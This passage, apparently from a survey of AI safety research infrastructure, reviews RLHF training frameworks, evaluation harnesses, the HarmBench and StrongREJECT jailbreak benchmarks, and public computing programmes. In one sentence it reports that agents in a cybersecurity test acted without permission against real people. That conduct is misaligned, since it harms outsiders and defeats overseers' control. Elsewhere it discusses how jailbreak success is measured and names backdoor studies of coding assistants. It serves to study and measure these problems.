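Reproducing a result with these frameworks is difficult for the same reason as in safe reinforcement learning, where "PPO" meant something different in each library. Huang and colleagues point out that a reward model can produce a score at every token, but only the score at the end of the text is meaningful. In one of their examples, the score was 0.65 at the end marker and −1.83 two tokens earlier. Code that reads the score from the wrong place will still run, but it will train the language model on almost meaningless numbers. Huang and colleagues also found that OpenAI's original paper and its released code gave different formulas for the reward model's starting values, so anyone who tried to repeat the work from the paper alone would have been misled.

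OpenRLHF includes the rule about the end marker among 11 tricks for keeping PPO stable. Others include starting the critic from the reward model's parameters and freezing the actor early in training while the critic trains. With these in place, Hu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO, using GPT-4 as the judge. PPO beat the starting model in 63.5% of comparisons and DPO in 60.1%. With only 160 prompts, each figure has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. PPO's answers were also 12% longer, and GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer either method.

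GRPO has similar problems. Masters and colleagues note that TRL offers five incompatible versions of it in a single settings file, so readers can't repeat an experiment if the paper says only "we used GRPO". One difference is how the program averages over words. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 words and one of 1,000, each earn a penalty of 1. If the program divides each penalty by the answer's length, each word of the short answer is penalized 0.01 and each word of the long one only 0.001. Training then discourages long wrong answers less strongly, and the model may learn to ramble when it is wrong. Masters and colleagues report that TRL, verl and OpenRLHF have different defaults for this and two other settings.

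Some bugs come from a mismatch between two pieces of software. Masters and colleagues describe a case in which verl's training code inserted an empty "thinking" section into a Qwen model's earlier answers, although the generation code had not. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, this shifted the text by dozens of tokens, so the program could assign credit to the wrong words. Six users independently reproduced the bug, which is good evidence that people use verl for long experiments.

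Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular training and testing repositories and found that none reported the number of failed rollouts alongside the main score. If the program that checks answers crashes, one library counts the answer as wrong, while TRL marks the score as missing. The researchers have a reason to stress the problem, because they want the field to adopt their format for publishing full rollout records, but they tie their claims about code to exact versions that anyone can inspect.

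Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results with AlignTune, their toolkit for running the same experiment on either TRL or Unsloth. Unsloth speeds up training by modifying a library that TRL also uses, so loading Unsloth can change an experiment meant to use only TRL. AlignTune keeps the two separate. With identical settings, the two libraries gave similar final results for both DPO and GRPO, and Unsloth was 1.28 times as fast for GRPO. This suggests that many differences between libraries come from settings rather than a deeper incompatibility. But the test was easy, since the models were small and Unsloth shares much of its code with TRL, which it builds on.

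A widely shared framework can spread a mistake to all its users at once. Researchers checking whether a safety result is real would learn more from repeating it in a second framework than from running more seeds in the first.

### How much of the use is for safety?

Both verl and OpenRLHF make some safety research easier. Sheng and colleagues tested verl on three algorithms, including Safe RLHF, and Hu and colleagues say OpenRLHF's design supports separate scores for usefulness and harm. But the verl paper also suggests using the framework for verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming. By 2025, the OpenRLHF team was presenting its framework as a way both to align models with human values and to raise "the upper bound of AI capabilities".

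Published uses lean toward capabilities research. *Kevin* used OpenRLHF to train a model to write efficient programs for graphics processors. Thinking Machines named four early users of Tinker, and three of them worked on capabilities: a Princeton team on proving theorems, a Stanford laboratory on chemistry, and Berkeley's SkyRL group on models that use tools. The fourth, and the only one outside a university, was the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on tasks in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they can't be trusted.

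These examples aren't a random sample, and companies like to advertise impressive results. A reliable estimate would require classifying a random sample of the papers that use each framework. Even then, many would be hard to classify, because work on a general assistant can improve safety without being safety research. In Tülu 3, for example, safety is one of the 12 scores in the main average, and the held-out tests cover every skill except safety. Yet one of the 70-billion-parameter model's largest gains over Meta's version was in safety, where it scored 88.3 compared with 76.5.

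The word "alignment" is also confusing because it can mean getting a model to do a particular job well. Lyngkhoi and colleagues call AlignTune an alignment toolkit, and its 43 built-in reward functions include honesty and toxicity, but their two main demonstrations are a wealth management assistant and a customer service agent for a bank. A count of papers that mention alignment would therefore greatly overstate the amount of safety research.

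Culture matters as well as software. Lambert worked on open RLHF at Hugging Face in 2023. In *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, published in Interconnects, he wrote that the team put capabilities ahead of safety, even though the company was known for its interest in ethics. He thought this probably reflected what open-source developers wanted. This is one person's view of an early period, but the examples from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with it.

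Funding can influence which safety questions a laboratory studies. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. It suggests topics such as safeguards that survive further training and ways to predict when a model will start exploiting flaws in its reward. The list is explicitly open-ended, but a laboratory short of processors has good reason to choose a topic from it, and the company that wrote it releases open-weight models itself.

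*PS-PPO* (2026) presents a method that reduces the memory and computation needed for RLHF, and says that it may open this research to academic groups and may also speed up the development of capable models. A Korean grant for safe reinforcement learning partly funded the work. Frontier labs can adopt such a method as easily as universities can, so it may let more academics take part without narrowing the gap between them and the labs.

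## HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and HarmBench: shared tests for models

A group that trains a model with verl or TRL can compare it fairly with other people's models only if everyone tests in the same way. Evaluation harnesses are meant to standardize this testing. Two of the best known are Stanford University's HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness, built by the non-profit EleutherAI. Other university researchers built shared tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used one of those tests in their safety reports.

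### What a harness fixes

A model can express the same answer in many different words, so a program can't grade it just by comparing its text with an answer key. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. Language models are the best tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, but they are also what the researchers are trying to test.

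Most test designers avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, but these still require many decisions. Someone has to choose the prompt's exact wording and spacing, and how many solved examples come before the question. The program can read the answer from the text the model writes or from the probabilities the model gives to each option. There are also different ways to calculate the final score. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions. An average over all the questions can differ by several percentage points from an average of the 57 subject scores.

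A harness stores these choices as code, so two groups that use the same version and settings run the same test. EleutherAI lets users of its LM Evaluation Harness decide which tests to run but supplies default settings for each. The harness also reports a standard error with each score, which is useful because many tests are small. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. A score of 80% on it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a model that scores 83% may be no better than one that scores 80%.

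Stanford's HELM, in contrast, came with a fixed plan of what to measure. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language, and seven kinds of metric. This gives 112 possible pairs, of which the team measured 98. The metrics include bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy, so anyone who ran the full set learned something about a model's harms along with its abilities. HELM's users can also read the individual prompts and answers behind a score. The documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists ten papers that used the software, on subjects from medicine to audio. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

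### One model, three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard ran EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the original code from the University of California, Berkeley. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares both programs with HELM on eight models. These are four of the results, as percentages:

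| Model | Original code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower in the harness than in the other two programs. It scored about 8 points higher than Falcon 40B in the original code but lower than Falcon 40B in the harness.

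All three programs gave the model five solved examples, so the number of examples can't explain the gap. But the prompts differed slightly. The harness left out an opening line that named the subject, and it added the word "Choices" before the options.

The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM had the model write its answer and marked it right only if it was the correct letter. The harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, each a letter followed by its text.

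Scoring complete answers can change which one wins. One MMLU question is about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The correct option, A, is "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option C is "via hexokinase". Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 60% and C 40%. The text of A has six more tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and the text of C has two, each with a probability of 0.95. The complete answers then have these probabilities:

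$$A: 0.6 \times 0.9^6 \approx 0.32 \qquad C: 0.4 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.36$$

The original code would mark this model right, but the harness would mark it wrong because the correct answer is longer. Some tests correct for length by averaging over tokens, another choice that a paper may not report.

The original code and HELM agreed to within 2.4 points on all eight models, so it made little difference whether the program limited the model to four letters. The harness's different scores could therefore come from its scoring of complete answers or from the small changes to the prompt. Hugging Face didn't test these separately, but the scoring is the more likely cause because the harness raised some scores and lowered others. GPT-NeoX-20B got about 26% in the original code, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 33% in the harness. A model that hasn't learned to answer with a letter may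 still assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the text of the others.

Biderman and colleagues found a similar pattern on ARC, a test of school science questions. On its easier set, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in a format that compares the text of each answer and 26.5% in an MMLU-style letter format. On the harder set, the newer Mixtral 8x7B scored 56.7% in the text format and 81.3% in the letter format. Biderman's team, whose organization made GPT-NeoX, thinks that if the letter format had been standard earlier, researchers might have wrongly concluded that the model's training data were worthless.

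Volunteers soon changed the harness to match the original MMLU code, and Hugging Face ran its models again. Safety researchers can make the same mistake when they use MMLU to check whether safety training has damaged a model's knowledge. If they compare their result with a published score from different software, a difference in how the test was run can look like damage.

Developers can also exploit a shared harness. Biderman's team reports that people fine-tuned models to match the formatting of the leaderboard's tests, including the symbols that separated parts of the prompt. This raised scores without improving the underlying abilities.

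Standard settings don't suit every model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models with the same five examples per subject and published all the prompts and answers, but Anthropic's Claude still needed different prompts.

### HarmBench: scoring refusals

MMLU has an answer key, but a test of refusals needs a judge to decide whether each answer is harmful. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different testing methods in earlier research, which made results impossible to compare across papers. Their team included researchers from the University of Illinois, Carnegie Mellon University, Berkeley, Microsoft and the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

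HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests in seven subject categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. It also groups them by form:

| Form | Requests | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A request that makes sense on its own |
| Copyright | 100 | A request to reproduce protected text |
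| Contextual | 100 | A request that depends on background text |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request that depends on an image |

One of HarmBench's contextual requests includes a profile of a voter and asks for a personal e-mail with false claims about election fraud. The team wanted requests like this because a search engine can't easily answer them. One researcher searched Google for 20 of the contextual requests and 20 requests from each of two earlier collections. The searches answered about half of the earlier requests and none of the contextual ones.

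HarmBench's main measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts that produce the harmful behaviour. In earlier research, this rate could change by up to 30% depending on how long the model's answer was allowed to be. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens.

For most requests, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that the team trained on labels from GPT-4. It counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the answer contains mistakes, so a model doesn't get credit for safety because it is incompetent. The team compared several judges with labels written by people:

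| Judge | Agreement on standard requests | Agreement on contextual requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 94.5% | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4 with an earlier prompt | 89.8% | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 71.1% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier | 68.4% | 64.0% | 66.9% |

The comparison favours HarmBench's judge somewhat, because Mazeika's team wrote both the judge's instructions and the rules for the human labels. The high agreement still matters, since even a small error rate can distort the scores of a well-defended model. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of the prompts and the judge is wrong 7% of the time in both directions, the measured rate is 0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 11%, more than twice the true figure. With a judge that is wrong 30% of the time, the measured rate would be 32%.

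HarmBench tested 33 models with 18 methods of producing test prompts, and no model resisted every method. A full test can take a lot of computing time. The slowest method needed about 20 minutes on an A100 processor to produce one prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model, so producing one for each of the 400 text requests would take about 133 GPU-hours. A laboratory can avoid this computation by reusing existing prompts, but the test is then weaker because nobody has adapted them to the new model.

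HarmBench uses a judge with open weights, partly because companies can change or withdraw their own models, as later happened to AlpacaEval's judge. HarmBench measures only harmful compliance, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score.

### StrongREJECT and empty answers

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, but a model may agree to a harmful request and still write something vague or useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found that existing tests often counted such answers as successes and rated jailbreaks as far more successful than human judges did. Many papers had reported success rates near 100%. The researchers worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

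Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, asks a judge model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. *GuidedBench* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal always scores 0. An answer rated 5 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores 4.

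Even this short formula can be misapplied, because sources differ on the rating scale. *GuidedBench* gives it as 0 to 5, but the judge's instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, use 1 to 5. An answer with the lowest rating on both questions should score 0. It does if the program first rescales the ratings so that 1 becomes 0, but it scores 0.2 if the program simply divides the average rating by 5. This difference could greatly change the average score of a model that often gives empty answers.

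StrongREJECT also instructs its judge to give the higher rating when in doubt. It still found less success in eliciting harmful answers than earlier tests did, which strengthens the case that those tests overcounted.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT can score the same answer differently because they measure different things. If a model writes malicious code that obviously won't work, HarmBench should count the attack as a success, while StrongREJECT should give the answer a low score. HarmBench's result is more useful for checking safety training, and StrongREJECT's for estimating how much a user gained.

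Later researchers have tried to measure these aspects separately. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposed separate scores for whether an answer breaks a safeguard, whether it has enough substance to be useful, and whether its harmful content is accurate. StrongREJECT doesn't fully capture accuracy, since a judge may find a wrong answer convincing. Zhou and colleagues found that an attack's success rate is a poor guide to whether a defender should fix it first.

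*Refusal Is Not Robustness* also points out that these methods all score a single answer to each prompt, even though a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, assuming the tries are independent. HarmBench always takes the model's most probable next token, so it would usually miss this risk.

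### Safety scores that follow capability

A reproducible safety benchmark can still mostly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many safety scores correlated closely with both capability and the computing power used in training. On such a benchmark, a company could train a larger model without new safety work and report the higher score as safety progress. The paper calls this "safetywashing" and recommends defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general capability.

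A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate with general capability. A model that knows more medicine may give fewer dangerous answers about drugs, and its users benefit whatever the reason. The correlation matters more for deciding what researchers should work on. If companies will achieve an improvement anyway by making models more capable, a small academic group can probably contribute more by working on something else.

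Comparing models from different companies makes it hard to tell whether size affects resistance to attack, because companies that train larger models may also do more safety training. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing models of different sizes from the same developer. Within six families of models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and resistance to attack. Differences between families were large, which suggests that training methods and data mattered much more than size.

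Tülu 3 provides similar evidence. It scored much higher on safety than Meta's chat version of the same base model, though their average scores were similar. These results show that a test can detect differences in safety training that general capability doesn't explain. They are compatible with *Safetywashing*, which found a close link between safety scores and general capability for many benchmarks, but not all.

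On some tests, greater capability can also make a model look less safe, even if its willingness to help with harm hasn't changed. For copyright requests, HarmBench counts a success only if the model reproduces the protected text. The largest models did this more often, probably because the smaller ones couldn't. StrongREJECT may have the same problem, since a weak model that tries to help but writes a poor answer gets a low harm score.

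Researchers can reduce both problems by comparing models of similar ability and reporting a model's willingness to answer separately from the quality of its answer. Neither step requires much extra computing power, so a university group could apply both to existing results.

### HELM's decline and the rise of Inspect

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will fix important bugs when they have time but will not add features or put new results on the leaderboards. The policy warns that tests may stop working as companies change their interfaces or retire models. Six months before the change, *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) had introduced a new leaderboard with the company Arabic.AI, but Stanford's maintainers no longer have enough time to support research collaborations.

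The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has taken on much of this kind of work and released a free framework called Inspect in May 2024. Each Inspect test has three parts: a dataset of questions and expected answers, a "solver" that obtains an answer from the model, and a scorer. In one example, the dataset contains short stories in which someone moves an object while another person is out of the room, and the model must predict where that person will look for it. The solver has the model reason step by step, answer, and criticize its answer. A model then checks whether the final answer is correct. Users can run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or on an open-weight model on their own computer, by changing one setting.

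Inspect can also test agents, which use tools and take many actions to complete a task. Agent tests have additional settings that affect scores. In a 2026 study listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability and how fast AI seemed to be improving. If a paper omits this limit, its results may therefore be as hard to compare with others as if it had omitted its MMLU prompt.

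There is good evidence that other organizations use Inspect. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial. Apollo said some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. METR, another evaluation group, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. AISI has an interest in promoting its software, but both groups now depend on it for their work.

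Inspect has more than 240 contributors and a companion collection of over 200 ready-made tests. Allaire says in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that UK AISI developed the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. According to AISI, outside groups have also written extensions, including tools from Transluce and Meridian for reading long records of an agent's actions. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), says in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics all use AISI's tools, but he gives no figures for each group.

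Apollo and METR already had skilled engineers, so Inspect mainly saved them time. It may matter more to a university group that could never have built such a system. But testing agents safely can still be difficult, even with free software. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had acted without permission against real people and organizations, and it later changed its security arrangements. A student can run MMLU on an ordinary research computer with little danger, but a test of hacking ability needs strong isolation and people who know how to maintain it.

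### What companies adopted

The clearest evidence that academic work influences company safety testing is in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a section on StrongREJECT. OpenAI lists StrongREJECT as one of two jailbreak tests on its evaluations page and describes it as academic. OpenAI's October 2025 update to the GPT-5 card lists one reference, the StrongREJECT paper.

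HarmBench's influence is easier to see in research. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a standard benchmark that is especially valuable for improving attacks and defences together. Mazeika's team had already used it to develop a safety training method, which took 128 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model.

A test in a system card doesn't necessarily affect a company's decisions. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* notes that GPT-5 performed about as well on StrongREJECT as the older o3 and GPT-4o. It also reports that several groups of researchers had already bypassed GPT-5's safeguards. A fixed set of test prompts can't show how a model will respond to new ones.

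Many benchmarks also stop being informative as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, collected benchmarks from 61 company reports and from highly cited papers, then studied 60 of them in detail. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its apparent ceiling and the differences between them are too small to be reliable. Their index is

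$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the expected statistical noise. An index near 1 means that the benchmark can hardly distinguish the top five.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, but the number depends heavily on how the team estimated noise. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the top and fifth models score 90% and 88%. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar's team uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats this test as if it had 20. The index is then 0.96, which counts as very high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.44, which is moderate. When the team used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the whole set changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about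 which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many have stopped being useful.

Some organizations have replaced tests that had become too easy for models. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that Hugging Face introduced a harder version of its leaderboard after a year because models had reached human-level scores on MMLU and ARC. Some models also seemed to have trained on the test questions. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that its standard test of forbidden content no longer gave a useful signal. It planned to stop publishing the results and had already written a harder replacement.

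In company safety reports, the tests that replace shared ones are often internal. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI estimated how often the model produced forbidden content on prompts resembling real users' traffic, which universities can't reproduce. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes new, harder tests of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 begins with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and severe misalignment, which go well beyond whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request.

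Internal tests can be more realistic, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of them. In the GPT-5.5 card, for example, OpenAI attributed one low score for hateful content to translation requests that didn't break its rules. That may well be correct, but people without the prompts and answers can't check it. With HarmBench or StrongREJECT, another researcher could examine the same requests and challenge the scoring.

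Companies have also shaped the academic tests. Mazeika's team based HarmBench's list of harms on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. EleutherAI's developers prefer to run a test the way people who train large models usually run it, even if the test's official code does it differently. Biderman and colleagues explain that the people who train these models are hard to persuade and have a lot of influence in the field. Many also keep their models private, so outsiders have to copy their methods to make any comparison.

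StrongREJECT probably changed how OpenAI and Anthropic measured resistance to jailbreaks, since both could have used only their own tests. There is much less evidence that academic benchmarks led companies to study new kinds of risk. MMLU, a test developed at a university, became a standard part of company reports, but it measures knowledge, and companies have a commercial reason to publish high scores on knowledge tests.

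## NDIF and public computing programmes: access to machines and models

Most free toolkits require users to find their own processors, and none gives access to models that companies keep private. Governments, universities and non-profits have set up shared machines to address the shortage of processors. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led from Northeastern University in Boston, also hosts large open-weight models on its machines so that researchers elsewhere can study how they work internally. Access to private models is harder to provide, because outsiders need the company's permission to use them.

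### Four processors for a few days

The usual figures on academic hardware come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a small survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, conducted over three weeks in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time on one experiment. Most (85%) had no budget for renting GPUs from cloud companies, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 or less out of 5.

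The team recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and about 60% were PhD students. People who were short of processors may have been more likely to reply, while researchers with few contacts may never have seen the survey, so the direction of any bias is unclear. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on these figures in November 2026.

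Access also varies widely around the typical figure. A professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four gaming cards, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

Four GPUs are enough for some of the work described earlier. Liang's team needed 152 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model with Safe RLHF, or about a day and a half on four GPUs if the work divides evenly. On the same assumption, the 1,850 GPU-hours of text generation for a large reasoning model would take about 19 days. Other jobs need more memory than four GPUs have. Training a 32-billion-parameter model at 14 bytes per parameter takes 448 gigabytes of memory, while four of the largest A100s have 320.

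Good engineering can make up for some missing hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-1B, a small open model, from scratch on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings. The best combination of existing speed and memory techniques would cut that to 18 days without changing the training recipe, about the same gain as adding five more A100s. But a 6.9-billion-parameter model would still take 170 days. The team timed a few training steps and extrapolated, so these figures leave out crashes and restarts.

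Renting more processors is expensive over the long run. Khandelwal's team estimated that a machine with eight A100s costs under $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) had already argued that funding agencies should pool their money in shared academic computing centres.

### Sending an experiment to a shared model

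NDIF serves interpretability research, the study of how a model computes its answers. Safety researchers hope it will reveal problems that a model's text doesn't show. This research requires access to activations, the numbers a model calculates while processing text, but commercial services return only the finished text, or at most some probabilities for each word.

Researchers can get activations from any open-weight model, but they have to run the model themselves. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) examined the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score under 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Much better open models existed by then, so the paper concluded that hardware and engineering constraints were probably holding researchers back.

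NDIF's solution is to keep the model on a central server and have researchers send their experiments to it. They write these experiments with NNsight, a free library that extends PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. One example in the paper uses Llama 3.1 8B and the unfinished sentence "The truth is the":

1. On an ordinary computer, the researcher loads an outline of the model, which lists its parts but doesn't contain its parameters.
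2. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that set three neurons, about halfway through the network, to a value of 10 at the last word. Another line asks for the model's output.
3. NNsight doesn't run these lines immediately. It records them as a graph, a map of which calculations depend on which, and sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file.
4. The server inserts the researcher's steps into the model's own calculation, runs both together and sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

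When a researcher switches on the three neurons, the model's answer changes to its opposite, for instance from "truth" to "lie". This is evidence that those neurons affect the answer, which the researcher couldn't establish just by observing them. To run the same experiment locally, the researcher removes one setting, `remote=True`.

The graph can read a value at any point in the network and write a new value at any later point. It can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same pass, because the late value doesn't exist when the earlier layer runs. NNsight accepts almost anything else a researcher could write in PyTorch.

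Many people can use one copy of a model at once, because each experiment's changes apply only to that experiment. If 20 researchers each loaded Llama 3.1 405B separately, they would need 20 large machines, most of them idle much of the time. By 2021, Anthropic had built Garçon, an internal tool for similar research. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model, because the tool lets users run arbitrary code, which makes sharing unsafe.

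The paper's speed tests support the case for sharing. They used activation patching, a common method that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. On the same local hardware, NNsight was about as fast as three other libraries. On NDIF, sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, but the user didn't have to wait for the model to load. Remote runs were faster than local ones for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

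### What NDIF offers, and to whom

NDIF's main funding is a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which said the grant would let researchers see inside models with more than 100 billion parameters. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, NSF had committed $6.2 million of it by August 2025, and the award ends in April 2028. The service will need new money to stay free after that.

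Its hardware belongs to Delta, a public computing cluster at the University of Illinois. NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, features models up to Llama 3.1 405B and says that users can have others loaded on demand. Each of Delta's largest machines has eight H200 processors with a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to run the 405-billion-parameter model, but not to train all of it:

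| Model size | Memory to run it (2 bytes per parameter) | Memory to train it fully (14 bytes per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 112 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 980 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 5,670 GB |

NDIF supports some training. NNsight can calculate gradients and run training loops, so a researcher can train a small component attached to a large model. One example is a probe, a simple classifier that detects a particular piece of information in the model's activations. But users can't permanently change the shared model, so a group that wants to train a large model with RLHF still needs its own processors and a framework such as verl.

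NDIF excludes closed models and offers free computing only to people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF also offers Workbench, a website where people who don't write code can run some experiments.

On its home page, NDIF claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. Its separate list of 32 papers that used NDIF is better evidence of use, though the list partly depends on researchers telling the team about their work. A summary for neuroscientists, *NDIF*, mentions results on how models represent concepts across languages, reason about people's beliefs and process sentences. These are basic questions about how models work, and their value for safety is indirect.

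### A European copy, and which models people chose

NDIF's server code is also free, and a German group tested whether others could use it. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025, *eDIF*) set up a copy at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences as part of a master's programme. The copy ran on eight workstation processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and sixteen researchers from seven European countries used it for six weeks in 2025.

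The installation worked, and demand grew to more than 700 requests on the busiest day. About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that it saved them 10% to 30% of their time, and another third estimated 30% to 50%. But few people gave feedback, and the percentages are consistent with only six respondents.

The main technical problem was moving data. Downloads of activations sometimes took 30 minutes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers, each with 8,192 main activations per token (a word or piece of a word). At two bytes each, that comes to 1.3 megabytes per token, so a modest collection of 100,000 tokens would produce 131 gigabytes, which would take 36 minutes to download at 60 megabytes per second. Researchers can avoid this by doing the analysis on the server and downloading only the result, but they have to plan the analysis in advance. The server also sometimes crashed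 when a model was split across several processors.

The pilot suggests that a lack of hardware may not be the only reason researchers study small models. Its users could choose a 70-billion-parameter model but mostly worked with an 8-billion-parameter model and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Some may have been testing their code before moving to the largest model, and six weeks gave them little time to do so. Others may prefer small models because they are easier to understand and already have a large literature.

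The pilot also provides little evidence about newcomers, because Heithoff and colleagues chose the 16 from 29 applicants partly for their expertise in interpretability. The service therefore helped people who had the skills but needed hardware, unlike a free code library, which helps people who have hardware but lack the skills.

### Public processor time

Researchers who need to train models can apply for time on general-purpose machines. The largest US effort to widen access is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot combines government computers with contributions from companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, by Allen and Taufer's count.

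Safety is a small part of NAIRR's work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects, including one on crop pests, one on cancer treatment, NDIF, and a University of Louisiana at Lafayette study of whether attackers can make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. The Louisiana study is a clear example of safety-related work at a university that few people would associate with frontier AI. NSF says many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without NAIRR, but it is describing its own programme and doesn't give a number.

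In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to make the pilot permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to SDSC (2026). The money pays for management and coordination. It can't be used to buy processors or fund research, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so the amount of computing available will still depend on what agencies and companies contribute.

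Researchers also have to queue for free time on public machines. ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on many of them, reports that jobs on Delta's H200 machines waited an average of 4.8 hours over 30 days and ran for an average of 1.7. The longest wait was 74 hours. Each job can use one eight-GPU machine for at most 48 hours, or 384 GPU-hours. A researcher would have to split the 1,850 GPU-hour job into five parts, saving the model after each part and queuing again for the next.

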